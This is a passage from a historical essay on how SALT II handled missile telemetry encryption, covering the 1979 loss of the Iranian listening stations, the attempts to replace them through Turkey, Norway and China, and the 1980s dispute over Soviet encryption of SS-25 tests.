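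The officials' answer also conflicted with the administration's warning in January, which had treated the encryption of an SS-18 test as a threat to verification. In May the administration described a repeat of the same test as harmless. Both statements are defensible, since the United States may have needed to establish a rule with the only examples it had, even if those examples did little damage. The Senate aide had a better objection, that analysts might not be sure they were watching an old missile if the Soviets had hidden the telltale data. Officials said that American listening posts and satellites could recognize a familiar test even when part of the telemetry was in code. That is plausible for a missile that analysts had recorded many times, but less so for an old missile with a slightly heavier payload, the kind of change that the 5 per cent rule was meant to catch.

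At the Vienna summit in June, where Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty, the Soviet side stated that "there must be no encryption of information involving parameters covered by the Treaty", according to the executive branch's report of the meeting, which the Federation quotes. It added that the two sides had an understanding on the subject. This was the clearest Soviet statement on encryption during the negotiations. It settled the question Gromyko had avoided in December, since forbidding the encryption of irrelevant data would make no sense. The Soviets still had not said which information involved those parameters.

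### What the clause allowed

The State Department's *1979 SALT II* (1979) contains the treaty and its agreed statements and common understandings, which explain how the two governments read particular articles. Article XV, paragraph 3 forbids deliberate concealment, and its Second Common Understanding sets the rule on telemetry. Each party may use various methods of transmitting telemetry during testing, "including its encryption", but neither may engage in deliberate denial of telemetry, for example by encrypting it, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

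SALT I included no express right to encrypt, and the Americans had maintained that under it neither side could conceal more than it did in 1972. The new clause was a gain for the Soviets in this respect, because they could now cite such a right and leave the Americans to show that a particular use of encryption fell under the exception.

To show that, they had to get past three expressions in the text:

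- "Deliberate denial" covers more than encryption, because the clause offers encryption only as an example. It could also cover recording the data on board and sending nothing. The word "deliberate" adds little where encryption is concerned, since nobody encrypts by accident.
- "Impedes" is weaker than "prevents". On its ordinary meaning, encryption impedes verification if it makes an estimate of throw-weight less accurate, even when radar still provides a rough figure. A government that wanted to encrypt could reply that verification by other means was still good enough.
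- "The provisions of the Treaty" limits the exception to data that bear on something the treaty regulates. Soviet negotiators cited accuracy as a subject on which they could encrypt, and Robinson's sources accepted this.

The table applies the clause to some typical channels. The last column gives one reasonable reading, and the two governments never agreed on a list.

| Channel | What it bears on | May a party encrypt it? |
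|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Launch-weight, throw-weight | No |
| Fuel flow and tank levels | Launch-weight, kind of propellant | No |
| Deceleration of a reentry vehicle | Weight of the reentry vehicle | Probably not, but radar could also help to estimate it |
| Combustion chamber pressure | No limit directly, but it helps analysts identify other channels | Unclear |
| Guidance errors | Accuracy, which the treaty did not limit | Yes |

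The limit was hard to apply to chamber pressure. If the Soviets encrypted it and left acceleration unencrypted, analysts would lose some evidence but keep the measurement most directly related to weight. Whether this impeded verification depended on how well American analysts could manage without the pressure data, which the Soviets couldn't know.

Once the Soviets encrypted a channel, analysts also could not tell what it contained, so they could not tell whether the Soviets were entitled to encrypt it. An official asked Robinson how the United States, if it permitted encryption on some channels, could be certain that none of that data related to verification. Analysts could sometimes check whether the remaining channels were enough to calculate the weights. If they were not, analysts knew that they lacked something they needed, but not which of the encrypted channels contained it.

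A list of protected channels would have avoided much of this, but Miller pointed out that more specific limits would have disclosed American intelligence capabilities, which the United States understandably wanted to protect. Such a list would have shown the Soviets which channels American analysts could identify and read, and where false readings would do the most damage. So the clause left each government to decide for itself whether the other's encryption had hindered it. Carter told Congress on the evening he returned from Vienna that the treaty barred the encryption of crucial missile test information, but the staff report that accompanied the treaty acknowledged that there were "no agreed criteria" for when a denial of telemetry could impede verification.

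### Judgement calls and a "Catch 22"

Warnke and Earle, who between them led the American delegation through the Carter years, were comfortable with the ambiguity. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that telemetry was only one of several ways to check the treaty, and that analysts would quickly notice if the Soviets began to hide important information. In their view, the United States could then complain in the Standing Consultative Commission, and both countries would stay free to protect genuine military secrets. American negotiators conceded to the Washington Post that deciding when encryption became impermissible was a "judgment call".

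They had some evidence for their position. By Robinson's account, the Soviets had stopped encrypting in the 1970s after the United States complained in the Commission, under a treaty that did not mention telemetry. But the Commission could not rule on disputes. It could only help two governments that wanted to settle one, and a complaint there would eventually raise the question of which channels the Americans needed. The intelligence agencies still had serious misgivings about the clause.

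Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the delegation, thought the United States had given in. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he called the wording of December 1978 a "Catch 22". The Soviets promised not to encrypt information that the agreement's provisions covered, but he said they then refused to include in the provisions what the Americans wanted covered. He remembered the American position as "No encryption, period", which had been the goal in 1977 but was no longer what Vance was asking for in Geneva.

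Rowny was right about how the clause worked. It protected only telemetry relevant to the treaty's other provisions, so each limit the negotiators dropped let each side encrypt more data. For example, the administration first wanted to restrict changes to guidance systems, and when it gave that up, it lost its claim to the guidance channels. But Rowny went too far in calling the exercise meaningless, because the final treaty limited launch-weight, throw-weight and the weight of reentry vehicles, and analysts needed some of the most informative channels to estimate those.

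Rowny had cabled his objections during the December talks to the Joint Chiefs, who stopped some of the concessions. Afterwards he considered resigning, but Vance persuaded him to stay and improve the treaty as far as he could, and to resign when the negotiators initialled it if he was still dissatisfied. Rowny retired from the Army in June 1979 and campaigned against ratification.

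## The loss of the Iranian stations in 1979

The Iranian stations closed within weeks of each other in early 1979, before Vance and Dobrynin had settled the dispute over encryption. CIA technicians abandoned Behshahr on 31 January, two weeks after the Shah fled. At Kabkan, revolutionaries took the American technicians captive, and they did not get out until late February, according to newspaper reports that FAS reprints. By 2 March the US government said that all 22 had left Iran. The Space Review mistakenly dates the evacuation to January 1978, when the Shah was still in power, but newspapers reported the closures as they happened in 1979.

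The Americans left Behshahr so quickly that their clothes were still in the houses and six barrels for destroying documents stood unused beside the radar dome. When two American correspondents visited in May, about 50 Iranian airmen were guarding the station under a 23-year-old lieutenant, who had orders to keep everything running until the two governments decided what to do with it. The station needed technicians to work, although the hum of machinery led some people to think it was still sending data to the United States.

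SALT II could not have prevented the loss of the stations. It would have barred the Soviet Union from interfering with them, but Iran was not a party and had no obligation to keep them open. A listening station on foreign soil can operate only while the host government permits it. The United States had already lost sites in Pakistan and Ethiopia, but in Iran it lost its two best sites almost overnight, when the treaty was nearly ready to sign.

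### What the stations had supplied

The main loss was Kabkan's data on the end of the first stage's burn, which analysts needed to estimate launch-weight. According to Bennett and Kupperman, the stations also had radar that followed missiles at low altitude. Bennett, who supported the treaty, conceded that several measurements were less certain without the Iranian stations.

The stations also gave early notice of tests. Daniel Graham, the former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said they had kept a 24-hour watch, which allowed the United States to alert satellites and send aircraft from Alaska to see the end of the flight. A jet needs about an hour to fly from Shemya to the impact area on Kamchatka, and an ICBM from Tyuratam gets there in about half that time, so the crew had to leave before the launch and needed notice of the preparations. Graham probably overstated how much depended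 on Iran, because the United States also got warnings from communications it intercepted elsewhere.

Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, thought the Iranian data useful but not essential. American sensors far beyond Iran, he wrote, could still follow the release of MIRVs and their descent. The CIA's *Press Clippings July 1979* (1979) reprints his letter to an Illinois newspaper.

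### One year or five

In April 1979 Admiral Turner told the Senate intelligence committee in a closed session that the United States could not fully make up for the loss of the stations until 1984. Senators critical of the treaty disclosed his testimony to *The New York Times*, which infuriated the White House. *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues* (Burt, 1979) reported that Carter's press secretary accused them of leaking a distorted version. But Defense Secretary Brown gave nearly the same date in public. *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (The New York Times, 1979) prints his statement of 17 April, in which he said that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984, but that regaining enough capability to verify SALT II "adequately" would take about a year.

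Turner and Brown therefore agreed on the longer figure, and the shorter one covered only the monitoring needed for SALT II. The stations had also collected a great deal unrelated to the treaty, and a CIA spokesman said that the United States did not need to replace that part immediately to guard against cheating. In their paper for the Mershon Center, Milburn and Watman explained that military planners want to know everything about an enemy's missiles, while someone checking a treaty needs to know only about the features it limits. They also thought that the checking was good enough if the chance of discovery deterred any significant violation, even if small ones went unnoticed.

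Brown also argued that the main task was to identify new or modified ICBMs, and that each such programme would need about 20 test flights over several years. American sensors might miss some flights and parts of others, but analysts would judge the programme as a whole. The arithmetic supports him if the misses are random. A system that caught only one flight in four would catch five out of 20 on average, and would miss all 20 about three times in a thousand.

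But losing the Iranian stations left a systematic gap. If every remaining station is too far away to receive the signal during the first stage's burn, analysts will lack the same data after the 20th flight as after the first. More flights would help only with the parts they could already observe. Brown's argument therefore worked well for detecting a new missile but less well for measuring one.

Critics went much further. A statement for Senator Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, called verification of the treaty impossible after the loss. Graham said that satellites could not supply the missing evidence until the end of the treaty period. In *The Verification Gap*, published in September, the columnist and former CIA official Cord Meyer (1979) wrote of a "gaping four-year hole". These critics accepted the government's date for full recovery but denied that anything useful would arrive sooner.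 That dispute depended on whether the United States could find a temporary substitute.

The day after his statement, Brown said on television that the United States would be able to verify the treaty from the moment it was ratified. He could defend this only because a new missile takes years to test, so a gap of a few months at the start would matter little.

*U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* (1979), a Reuter dispatch in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that the administration also released some previously secret data in late April. The United States had tracked an SS-18 from Tyuratam to Kamchatka on 19 April, after the stations had closed. It had also tracked a more sophisticated test on 26 December, when it still had Behshahr and Kabkan, but officials said that this information had also come from elsewhere.

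These were good reasons to believe that the United States would notice a test, but weaker evidence that it could check the limits on weight. Radar can track a missile to its target without showing whether its launch-weight is 6 per cent too high. Analysts had recorded the SS-18 many times. John Glenn, a Democratic senator from Ohio and former astronaut, said that he was still not convinced.

### Planes over Turkey

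The government's preferred stopgap was the U-2, fitted with new antennas to pick up telemetry. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. spy eyes blinkered by loss of Iran posts* reports that Turner acknowledged the plan in April. Robinson wrote that the planes were to fly from Pakistan, but the United States had just cut off aid to that country over its attempt to build a uranium enrichment plant. An official also told him that the U-2's antennas were far less sensitive than a ground station's, and that the crew would have to know about a test well in advance. The Iranian stations had helped to provide that kind of warning.

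By May the plan had changed. The U-2s would fly from a British base in Cyprus into Turkish airspace near the Soviet border, according to a newspaper editorial, *A Cold Welcome for the Black Widow* (1979). The horizon calculation that gives 42 km for Kabkan also gives a rough estimate of what such flights could have achieved. The table puts every ground site except Kabkan at sea level, and its distances for the planes, China and Norway are approximate.

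| Listening position | Distance to Tyuratam | Height at which the missile appears | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabkan, Iran | 1,030 km | 42 km | Lost in February 1979 |
| Behshahr, Iran | 1,310 km | 100 km | Lost on 31 January 1979 |
| U-2 at 20 km, eastern Turkey | 1,700 km | 73 km | Turkey insisted on Soviet consent |
| WB-57 at 14 km, eastern Turkey | 1,700 km | 87 km | Turkey declined |
| Trabzon, Turkey | 2,000 km | 235 km | Too far away |
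| Korla, western China | 1,900 km | 210 km | Reportedly working by 1981 |
| North-eastern Norway | 3,200 km | 600 km | Useful only for other test sites |

A U-2 over eastern Turkey would have done better than Behshahr but worse than Kabkan. On some flights it might have recorded telemetry from the last seconds of the first stage's burn.

Ground stations in Turkey could not replace the Iranian ones. In Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979), Graham said the Caucasus Mountains blocked their view of the early part of the flight, but the Earth's curve would have hidden it even without the mountains. Bennett suggested launching small research rockets to follow the tests from above the horizon, though there is no sign that the government adopted the idea.

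After Congress lifted its arms embargo, Turkey reopened American bases only provisionally, under an arrangement due to expire on 1 October 1979. The Press' *Turkey stalls on vital U.S. bases* (1979) reported that Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher went to Ankara in early May and left without an agreement. Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit wanted more economic and military help. He was one vote short of a parliamentary majority, according to the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1979). Paul Henze, who handled Turkey on Brzezinski's staff, had predicted on 1 May that Ecevit was too weak to approve the flights soon.

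Ecevit would not permit the American spy flights unless the Soviet Union accepted them. *Bazaar Diplomacy* (1979), a *Washington Post* editorial, called this startling in a NATO ally. But Turkey shared a border with the Soviet Union, was not a party to SALT II, and had signed a declaration of good-neighbourly relations with Moscow in 1972. *Turkey and US Security Between NATO and the Islamic World* (2023) traces some of Turkey's caution to that declaration. American pressure did not help. *Ecevit Called Irate on Spy-Flight Plea* (Gage, 1979) reports that Ecevit lost his temper when officials appeared to link permission for the flights with promised economic aid.

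The condition gave Moscow a veto over how the United States monitored Soviet missiles. American diplomats hoped that the Soviets would not use it, because they wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. In May the United States raised the flights with the Soviet government, and a Western diplomat in Moscow said the Soviets might agree privately or say nothing, according to The Washington Post's *U.S. in Moscow Broaches SALT Verification Flights* (1979).

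Carter raised the question with Brezhnev himself in Vienna on 18 June, the day they signed SALT II. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he asked the Soviets only to tell Turkey they had no objection, or to keep quiet if the United States told Turkey so. He did not ask for their approval. He told Brezhnev that the Iranian stations had served only to check compliance with SALT. This was untrue, since the Behshahr station had begun listening 14 years before SALT I, and the Soviets had been watching the stations long enough to know it.

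Reading from a prepared brief, Brezhnev replied that the two sides had agreed to rely on national technical means and that the United States now wanted to add cooperative measures. He said his position would not change even if the Americans offered to let Soviet planes fly from Cuba in return. When Carter pressed him, he agreed to think about it. Within weeks the Soviet Union refused through diplomatic channels (Oberdorfer 1979, *Soviet Union Declines to Accept U2 Flights Over Turkey*).

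Soviet officials gave a British journalist, Henry Brandon, two reasons for objecting to the U-2 flights. The plane was notorious in the Soviet Union, and they believed that the Americans wanted to use the flights to collect other intelligence. That suspicion was reasonable, because an antenna that receives telemetry near a border will also receive other signals.

In August the administration proposed a less notorious plane, the two-seat WB-57, which Meyer calls the EB-57. It flew at about 45,000 feet, well below the U-2, and would have been based in Turkey with a Turkish crew member aboard. The Turkish government liked this plan even less because it would involve Turkey more deeply. On 19 September Ecevit told the American ambassador, Ronald Spiers, that Turkey had not changed its original position, and that a senior Soviet official had just told visiting Turkish parliamentarians that Moscow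 firmly opposed the U-2 flights.

Spiers's *Telegram From the Embassy in Turkey to the Department of State* shows that the vague wording of the SALT agreements had become a problem. Ecevit was willing to go ahead if the two superpowers had an understanding that "national technical means" included planes like the U-2, but they had no such understanding. The vagueness had suited Washington and Moscow in 1972, but it left Turkey without a text to cite if Moscow complained. Spiers suggested that the Senate might attach a reservation about verification from third countries, which would at least have put the American interpretation on record.

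Henze saw bad faith. When he forwarded the telegram to Brzezinski, he asked why the Soviets were intimidating the Turks if they wanted the treaty. A less sinister explanation is that they did want it but thought the Senate would approve it anyway, or cared more about keeping spy planes away from their border than about a few extra votes.

### Norway, new satellites and China

After the Soviet refusal in July, American officials took more interest in improving listening stations in Norway and combining them with a better satellite. A missile from Tyuratam would have had to climb to about 600 km before Norwegian stations could pick up its signal, so they would have missed its boost phase. But the far north-east of Norway is only about 900 km from Plesetsk, the northern range where the Soviets tested solid-fuel ICBMs. A missile launched there would have come into view at about 50 km, nearly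 as low as a missile from Tyuratam did at Kabkan. The Norwegian stations would therefore have improved coverage of Plesetsk, and the satellite would have had to cover Tyuratam.

The United States already had RHYOLITE satellites that could intercept telemetry from a missile's earliest moments, but the signal that reached them was very weak. Meyer wrote that the government admitted to senators that it could not collect crucial data until it designed and built a special satellite, which Turner expected in 1984. Some officials blamed Turner for part of the delay, and Burt reported that Turner was said to have vetoed earlier proposals to replace the stations with satellites.

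The substitute that apparently worked was in China, and the evidence comes from journalists and unnamed officials. According to NPR Illinois (2022), China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, and Turner agreed in 1979, in a meeting of about 45 minutes, to build and run stations in western China that would monitor Soviet missile tests. China would get advanced technology in return. If so, Carter already had this arrangement when he promised Brezhnev in Vienna that American relations with China would never be at the Soviet Union's expense.

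American officials confirmed the cooperation in June 1981. U.S. News & World Report's *Spying on Russia, With China's Help* (1981) describes two stations that had been working for months. Time described one in the Tian Shan mountains. Chinese operators had been running its American equipment for about a year, with only occasional visits from American technicians. By that account, the station began work around mid-1980, close to Brown's one-year estimate, although he had not mentioned China in public.

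ThePrint, summarizing the journalist Jane Perlez, says the two stations were at Qitai and Korla and reportedly collected better data on Soviet tests than the stations in Iran had. That is hard to believe for the first minutes of a flight from Tyuratam, because Korla is about 1,900 km from the launch pads. Even a station on a 3-km mountain at the Soviet border would have received nothing until a missile above the pad had climbed to about 85 km. The stations were better placed to cover the Soviet anti-missile range at Sary Shagan, about 1,100 km from Korla. They were also better placed to cover the later part of an ICBM's boost, because missiles bound for Kamchatka flew east.

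Monitoring from China also left the United States dependent on the goodwill of a host government, the weakness that had just led to the loss of its stations in Iran. The United States had formally recognized the Chinese government only on 1 January 1979, and this time Chinese staff operated the equipment.

### The Senate debate

Glenn's opinion mattered because other senators trusted his technical judgement. In April, in a speech at the christening of a submarine, he planned to warn that the loss of the Iranian stations had raised serious doubts about verification, and to propose ways of putting the two countries' monitoring on an equal footing. Carter spoke to him by telephone for half an hour beforehand and persuaded him to drop those passages. Howard Baker of Tennessee, a leading Senate Republican, said that he was leaning against the treaty and that nobody could legitimately call it verifiable.

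Turner annoyed the White House again by refusing to say whether monitoring was good enough. He considered this a political question, and would say only how well his agency could monitor each provision. The distinction was sensible. Intelligence officers can estimate the chance of detecting a missile that is 10 per cent too heavy, but whether that chance is good enough depends on how much harm such a missile would do and what the treaty is worth. Turner's refusal left the administration without the endorsement that would have carried the most weight.

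At the hearings in July, Brown said it was inconceivable that the Soviets could develop, test and deploy a new ICBM without being caught. He claimed that the United States detected every new one while it was still on the drawing board, according to Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979). Glenn replied that Brown played down telemetry, which analysts considered the key. The two men were partly addressing different questions, since Brown was describing how hard it would be to hide a whole missile programme and Glenn was worried about checking what the missiles could do.

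Glenn considered three reservations, under which the Senate would urge the Soviets not to encrypt any telemetry, the administration would tell Congress whenever it complained to the Standing Consultative Commission, and the Soviets would have to announce all their ICBM tests in advance. Advance notice would have replaced some of the early warning lost in Iran, since planes and ships could have been in position for every test. The United States already announced its own tests because they crossed international waters. But requiring the Soviets to announce theirs meant reopening the negotiations, and State Department officials expected them to refuse.

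Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 25 July that he had withheld his support for the treaty in Vienna because of the loss of the Iranian stations, according to the committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979). Briefings in Washington had since satisfied him that the Soviets could not commit a "militarily significant" violation undetected, meaning one that could affect the strategic balance. This was a much looser test than the 5 per cent rule. Meyer reported in September that assurances about Turkey had won Toon over, and that officials feared he might change his mind again now that the Turkish plan had failed.

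Supporters of the treaty could also cite the loss as an argument for it. Scoville wrote that replacing the stations would be more urgent without SALT II, because the treaty made Soviet forces easier to monitor. Many opponents would have been against the treaty even if the stations had not been lost. Kupperman said that a bad agreement would still be bad if the United States could verify it completely, and he took Turkey's deference to Moscow as proof that the balance of power had shifted. The loss mattered most to senators who, like Glenn, wanted to vote for a treaty they could check.

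Joseph Biden, a Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, predicted in July that verification would decide the vote. By September the administration also had to explain why American intelligence had taken so long to notice a Soviet brigade in Cuba. In November the committee endorsed SALT II by nine votes to six, with Glenn voting against. The full Senate never voted, so nobody knows how many senators would have opposed the treaty because of the loss of the Iranian stations.

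## The dispute over Soviet encryption and the SS-25, 1981 to 1986

The Senate never approved SALT II, so the treaty's limit on encryption soon rested only on promises that either government could withdraw. According to the Washington Post, the Soviet Union sharply increased its encryption of telemetry around 1981. In 1983 it began testing the SS-25, a missile the Reagan administration thought the treaty forbade, and encrypted much of the data that could have shown whether the administration was right.

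### Ways of hiding a test

The dispute over encryption concerned three new Soviet missiles. The Soviets encrypted telemetry from all three, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The SS-24 was an ICBM with ten warheads, roughly comparable to the MX that the United States was developing. The SS-25 was a small ICBM with one warhead, closer to the American Minuteman II, and the Soviets planned to carry it on trucks. *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25* (Timbie 1985), a State Department memorandum, made these comparisons for the deputy secretary because officials kept confusing the two missiles. The third missile, the SS-N-20, was an SLBM with several warheads.

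Outsiders can record an encrypted signal but not read it. American officials worried that the Soviets were also using methods that left little or nothing to record, including encapsulation. In April 1979 officials told Robinson that the Soviets had developed "a tape bucket" and might already have tried it on an ICBM. After a stage separated, the missile ejected a capsule holding the recorded data from that part of the flight. The capsule came down by parachute, with a radio beacon to guide its recovery. The reentry vehicle carried a recording of the last part of the flight and also landed by parachute.

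Relying on capsules is risky because a missile that blows up may destroy the recording that would explain the failure. The United States had used capsules too, but for reentry, when the heat around the vehicle blocks radio signals. The Federation pointed out that these capsules still denied data to the other side.

A missile can also transmit in a narrow beam aimed at one receiver. A beam's width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. At 61 megahertz, the frequency on which operators at Sinop first recorded Soviet telemetry, the wavelength is almost 5 metres, so any antenna small enough for a missile radiates in nearly every direction. At 10,000 megahertz the wavelength is 3 centimetres, and an antenna half a metre across produces a beam of about 4 degrees. A thousand kilometres away, that beam is about 75 km wide, and a listener outside it receives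 very little.

*Violating SALT*, a short paper published in June 1984 by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, added a charge of jamming. It repeated newspaper reports that the Soviets had been interfering with American satellites since shortly after they shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, and that the interference coincided with missile tests. Jamming would have been a plainer violation than encryption, because SALT II banned any interference with national technical means, whether or not it impeded verification. The administration did not include jamming among the violations it announced in February 1985, but it said then that it was keeping some other issues secret.

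### From 30 to 98 per cent

Published estimates of how much of their telemetry the Soviets encrypted range from 30 to 98 per cent. The Federation, which gave that range in 1984, noted that the actual level was classified. The Heritage Foundation put the figure for the SS-25 at more than 90 per cent without naming a source. Reagan wrote of "almost total encryption" in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a secret 1987 order.

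These figures are weak evidence because nobody explained what they were percentages of. They could refer to channels, individual measurements, minutes of flight or whole tests, and the high and low figures may come from different missiles. They also leave out any data a missile recorded in a capsule and never transmitted.

The treaty banned encryption that impeded verification, so even an exact percentage of encrypted channels would not have shown whether the Soviets were violating it. Encrypting a smaller share could be the worse violation. Suppose a missile sends 50 channels and its engineers encrypt 98 per cent of them. If the one readable channel is acceleration, analysts can still work out the proportions of each stage. If the engineers encrypt only 30 per cent, but the 15 hidden channels include acceleration and everything that closely follows it, analysts would learn almost nothing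 about weight from the temperatures and voltages in the other 35.

Ralph Earle, who had led the American delegation at the end of the SALT II talks, told the Washington Post in 1986 that in his "subjective view" the Soviets increased encryption once the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty and would merely avoid undercutting it. The timing fits his view, because the increase began around 1981. The SS-24 and SS-25 first flew in 1982 and 1983, so the need to protect them can't explain the increase.

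Earle's explanation accounts better for why the Soviets felt free to encrypt than for why they wanted to. They had already encrypted tests heavily in 1978 and early 1979, when they still had reason to expect ratification. The Federation suggested they might also have wanted to hide the accuracy of their new missiles, as the treaty allowed, because the United States was looking for ways to make its own ICBMs harder to destroy.

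### The exchange in the Standing Consultative Commission

The Standing Consultative Commission was the obvious place to complain, but the new administration was unsure whether to use it. Everard's thesis on the Commission, *Arms Control Discourse*, reports that officials argued in early 1981 about whether to keep observing the SALT agreements at all, and that the session planned for March did not open until 27 May. The Federation reports that the administration then hesitated for months to raise encryption, reportedly because a complaint would lend legitimacy to a treaty it did not intend to ratify. It finally raised the issue in 1983, both in the Commission and through diplomats.

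The Soviets replied that their encryption did not impede verification, but that the two sides could discuss it if the United States said which channels it needed. American officials told the Federation privately that Washington had refused, saying that the Soviets already knew which channels these were and that there was no need for further discussion. According to Gertz, the secret American compliance report of 1984 gives another reason for the refusal, which is that naming the channels would have shown the Soviets the limits of American collection.

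The two reasons seem to contradict each other, since an answer the Soviets already knew would have given nothing away, but they make more sense if the Soviets were asking two questions. Any missile engineer could have named the measurements that bear on launch-weight and throw-weight, starting with the acceleration of each stage. But only the Americans knew which of these they could not obtain from radar, satellites or ships. Gertz's account suggests that the Soviet commissioner wanted to know the second, since he asked for the parameters of the information that the Americans could not pick up.

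The United States could probably have answered the easier question by naming the channels, as the Federation urged. The Federation argued that if the Soviets were already blocking those channels, admitting their importance would do little further damage. This was a reasonable argument by 1983, when the Soviets had made much of the telemetry from their new missiles unreadable. But a list would have implied permission to encrypt everything else, including channels that mattered only because they helped analysts identify others. The Soviets had also offered only to discuss the subject, so Washington would have given up information without any promise of less encryption.

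The Soviet position was weaker because Moscow could not know how well American analysts managed without the encrypted channels. Moscow also had a standard it could apply without knowing this. At the Vienna summit, it had reportedly ruled out encrypting information on the parameters the treaty covered, and Soviet engineers knew which of their channels contained that information.

According to Gertz, when the Americans asked why the Soviets had concealed data from an SS-25 test, one Soviet commissioner denied that they had, but added that neither side had "strict obligations" to follow a treaty that had not been ratified. Legally he had a point, although the Soviet government had said it would abide by the treaty. American diplomats warned that encryption was becoming a "serious obstacle" to any new arms agreement.

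In *Salt Shakers* (July 1985), Steven Miller thought that the Soviets were unwilling to discuss questions about SALT II because the United States had refused to ratify it. He considered the encryption problem easier to fix than the SS-25, because the Soviets could encrypt less in future tests but could not undo the tests of a forbidden missile.

### What the United States charged

In 1983 Congress asked the president to report on Soviet compliance. Reagan sent the first report on 23 January 1984, and the Reagan Library (1984) publishes his message with a summary of the findings. The administration concluded that Soviet encryption practices were "a violation of a legal obligation prior to 1981" and after that a violation of "their political commitment". It described the encryption of telemetry from new missiles as a "deliberate impeding of verification".

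The change of wording at 1981 reflects the treaty's odd legal status. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not "defeat the object and purpose" of it. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to ratify. The United States made this clear in 1981, and after that SALT II rested only on parallel promises by the two governments. A government that broke its promise gave the other a reason to drop its own but did not break the law.

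The finding for the years before 1981 is harder to justify. Breaking one clause of a treaty does not necessarily defeat the treaty's purpose, and the summary does not explain how Soviet encryption had defeated it. The summary also names no test from that period, and most accounts date the sharp increase in encryption to about 1981.

The administration was more cautious about the SS-25. It called the missile a "probable violation" of the rule allowing each side one new type of ICBM, and admitted that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous". It also charged that even if the SS-25 was a modernized version of an older missile, as the Soviets claimed, it broke the rule that a single reentry vehicle must weigh at least half as much as the missile's total throw-weight. The administration based this charge on "the one test for which data are available".

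In a message to Congress on 1 February 1985, Reagan dropped the word "probably", which the administration had used a year earlier, and said that the Soviet Union had violated the limit on new types (Reagan Library, 1985). He also repeated the charges about encryption and the weight of the reentry vehicle. The next report, in December 1985, referred to convincing evidence.

As the case against the SS-25 grew stronger, it became easier to doubt that encryption had prevented the United States from checking the treaty. The secret version of the December 1985 report also gives reason for doubt. Gertz reported that in it the administration accused the Soviets of a further violation, involving the throw-weight of a submarine-launched missile, but left this out of the public version because it had used sensitive equipment to detect the violation. American analysts evidently still had some way of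 estimating throw-weight. But the treaty banned encryption that "impedes" verification, and a two-year delay between the first test of the SS-25 and a firm finding could reasonably count as impeding it.

### The missile that Moscow called an SS-13

The Soviets told the United States that the SS-24 was their one permitted new type. On 8 February 1983 they tested the SS-25 from Plesetsk. When the Americans asked about it, the Soviets said it was a modernized SS-13, a three-stage solid-fuel missile they had first tested in 1965. They had deployed only 60 SS-13s, partly because of trouble with the guidance system and motors.

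To satisfy the 5 per cent rule, the SS-25 only had to match an existing missile closely enough; it did not need to descend from the SS-13. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM*, a later data sheet on the SS-25, it descended from the SS-16 and the SS-20. The Soviets could not name the SS-16 as the older missile, because SALT II prohibited them from producing, testing or deploying it. The SS-13 had the same number of stages and the same kind of fuel as the SS-25.

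The same data sheet dates the approval of the SS-25 programme to July 1977, almost two years before Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty. The missile was therefore in development when Soviet negotiators proposed in 1978 that the 5 per cent rule should restrict only increases in size. In 1984 the Federation suspected that the negotiators had planned all along to use the SS-13 as a loophole, and thought the United States should have specified which Soviet missiles could be modernized.

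The American objection rested on throw-weight, as Timbie noted. In 1986 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told the press that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's. Everard gives an American estimate of about 90 per cent greater, and the Federation's data sheet reports a claim that it was double the SS-13's.

### How wrong the estimates would have to be

If the SS-25 appeared to have 1.5 times the throw-weight of the SS-13 but had no more than 1.05 times, the combined error in the American estimates was a factor of at least 1.5/1.05, or about 1.43. The error could have been in either estimate or split between them. The table shows how large it would have had to be for each published figure. The last column assumes that analysts underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25 by the same factor.

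| American estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight | Combined error needed to fit the 5 per cent rule | Error in each estimate, if shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the SS-13's | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 times | 1.81 | 1.35 |
| 2 times | 1.90 | 1.38 |

For example, if American analysts had estimated 700 kg for the SS-13 and 1,050 kg for the SS-25, the true figures would have had to be about 840 kg and 880 kg.

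Such an error was possible but unlikely. If the errors for each missile were random and independent, and the typical error was 10 per cent, analysts would be wrong by a combined factor of 1.43 in this direction less than one time in a hundred. If the typical error was 20 per cent, this would happen about one time in ten.

An error of 20 per cent is plausible for the SS-13. The United States had incomplete data on it, all from the 1960s, and its solid fuel made the work harder. Many of the methods Brandwein described for finding a missile's absolute size, such as timing the sloshing in a tank or watching the liquid level fall, work only with liquid propellants. The Federation noted in early 1984 that the SS-25 had flown only four or five times and that the Soviets had encrypted its telemetry. During at least one test, the American ships that watched the impact area were reportedly not operating.

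### What counts as throw-weight

At a press conference on 4 June 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, argued instead that the Americans had measured the wrong things. According to Everard, he said that their figure for the SS-13 left out its penetration aids and a device for guiding the warhead, and that their figure for the SS-25 included a package of instruments that the Soviets carried only on tests.

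He was right that penetration aids and aiming devices counted as throw-weight. But the United States had not detected any penetration aids on the SS-13, and the Soviets would not describe the aids or give their weight. The Federation had reported in 1984 that the SS-13 had no aiming device.

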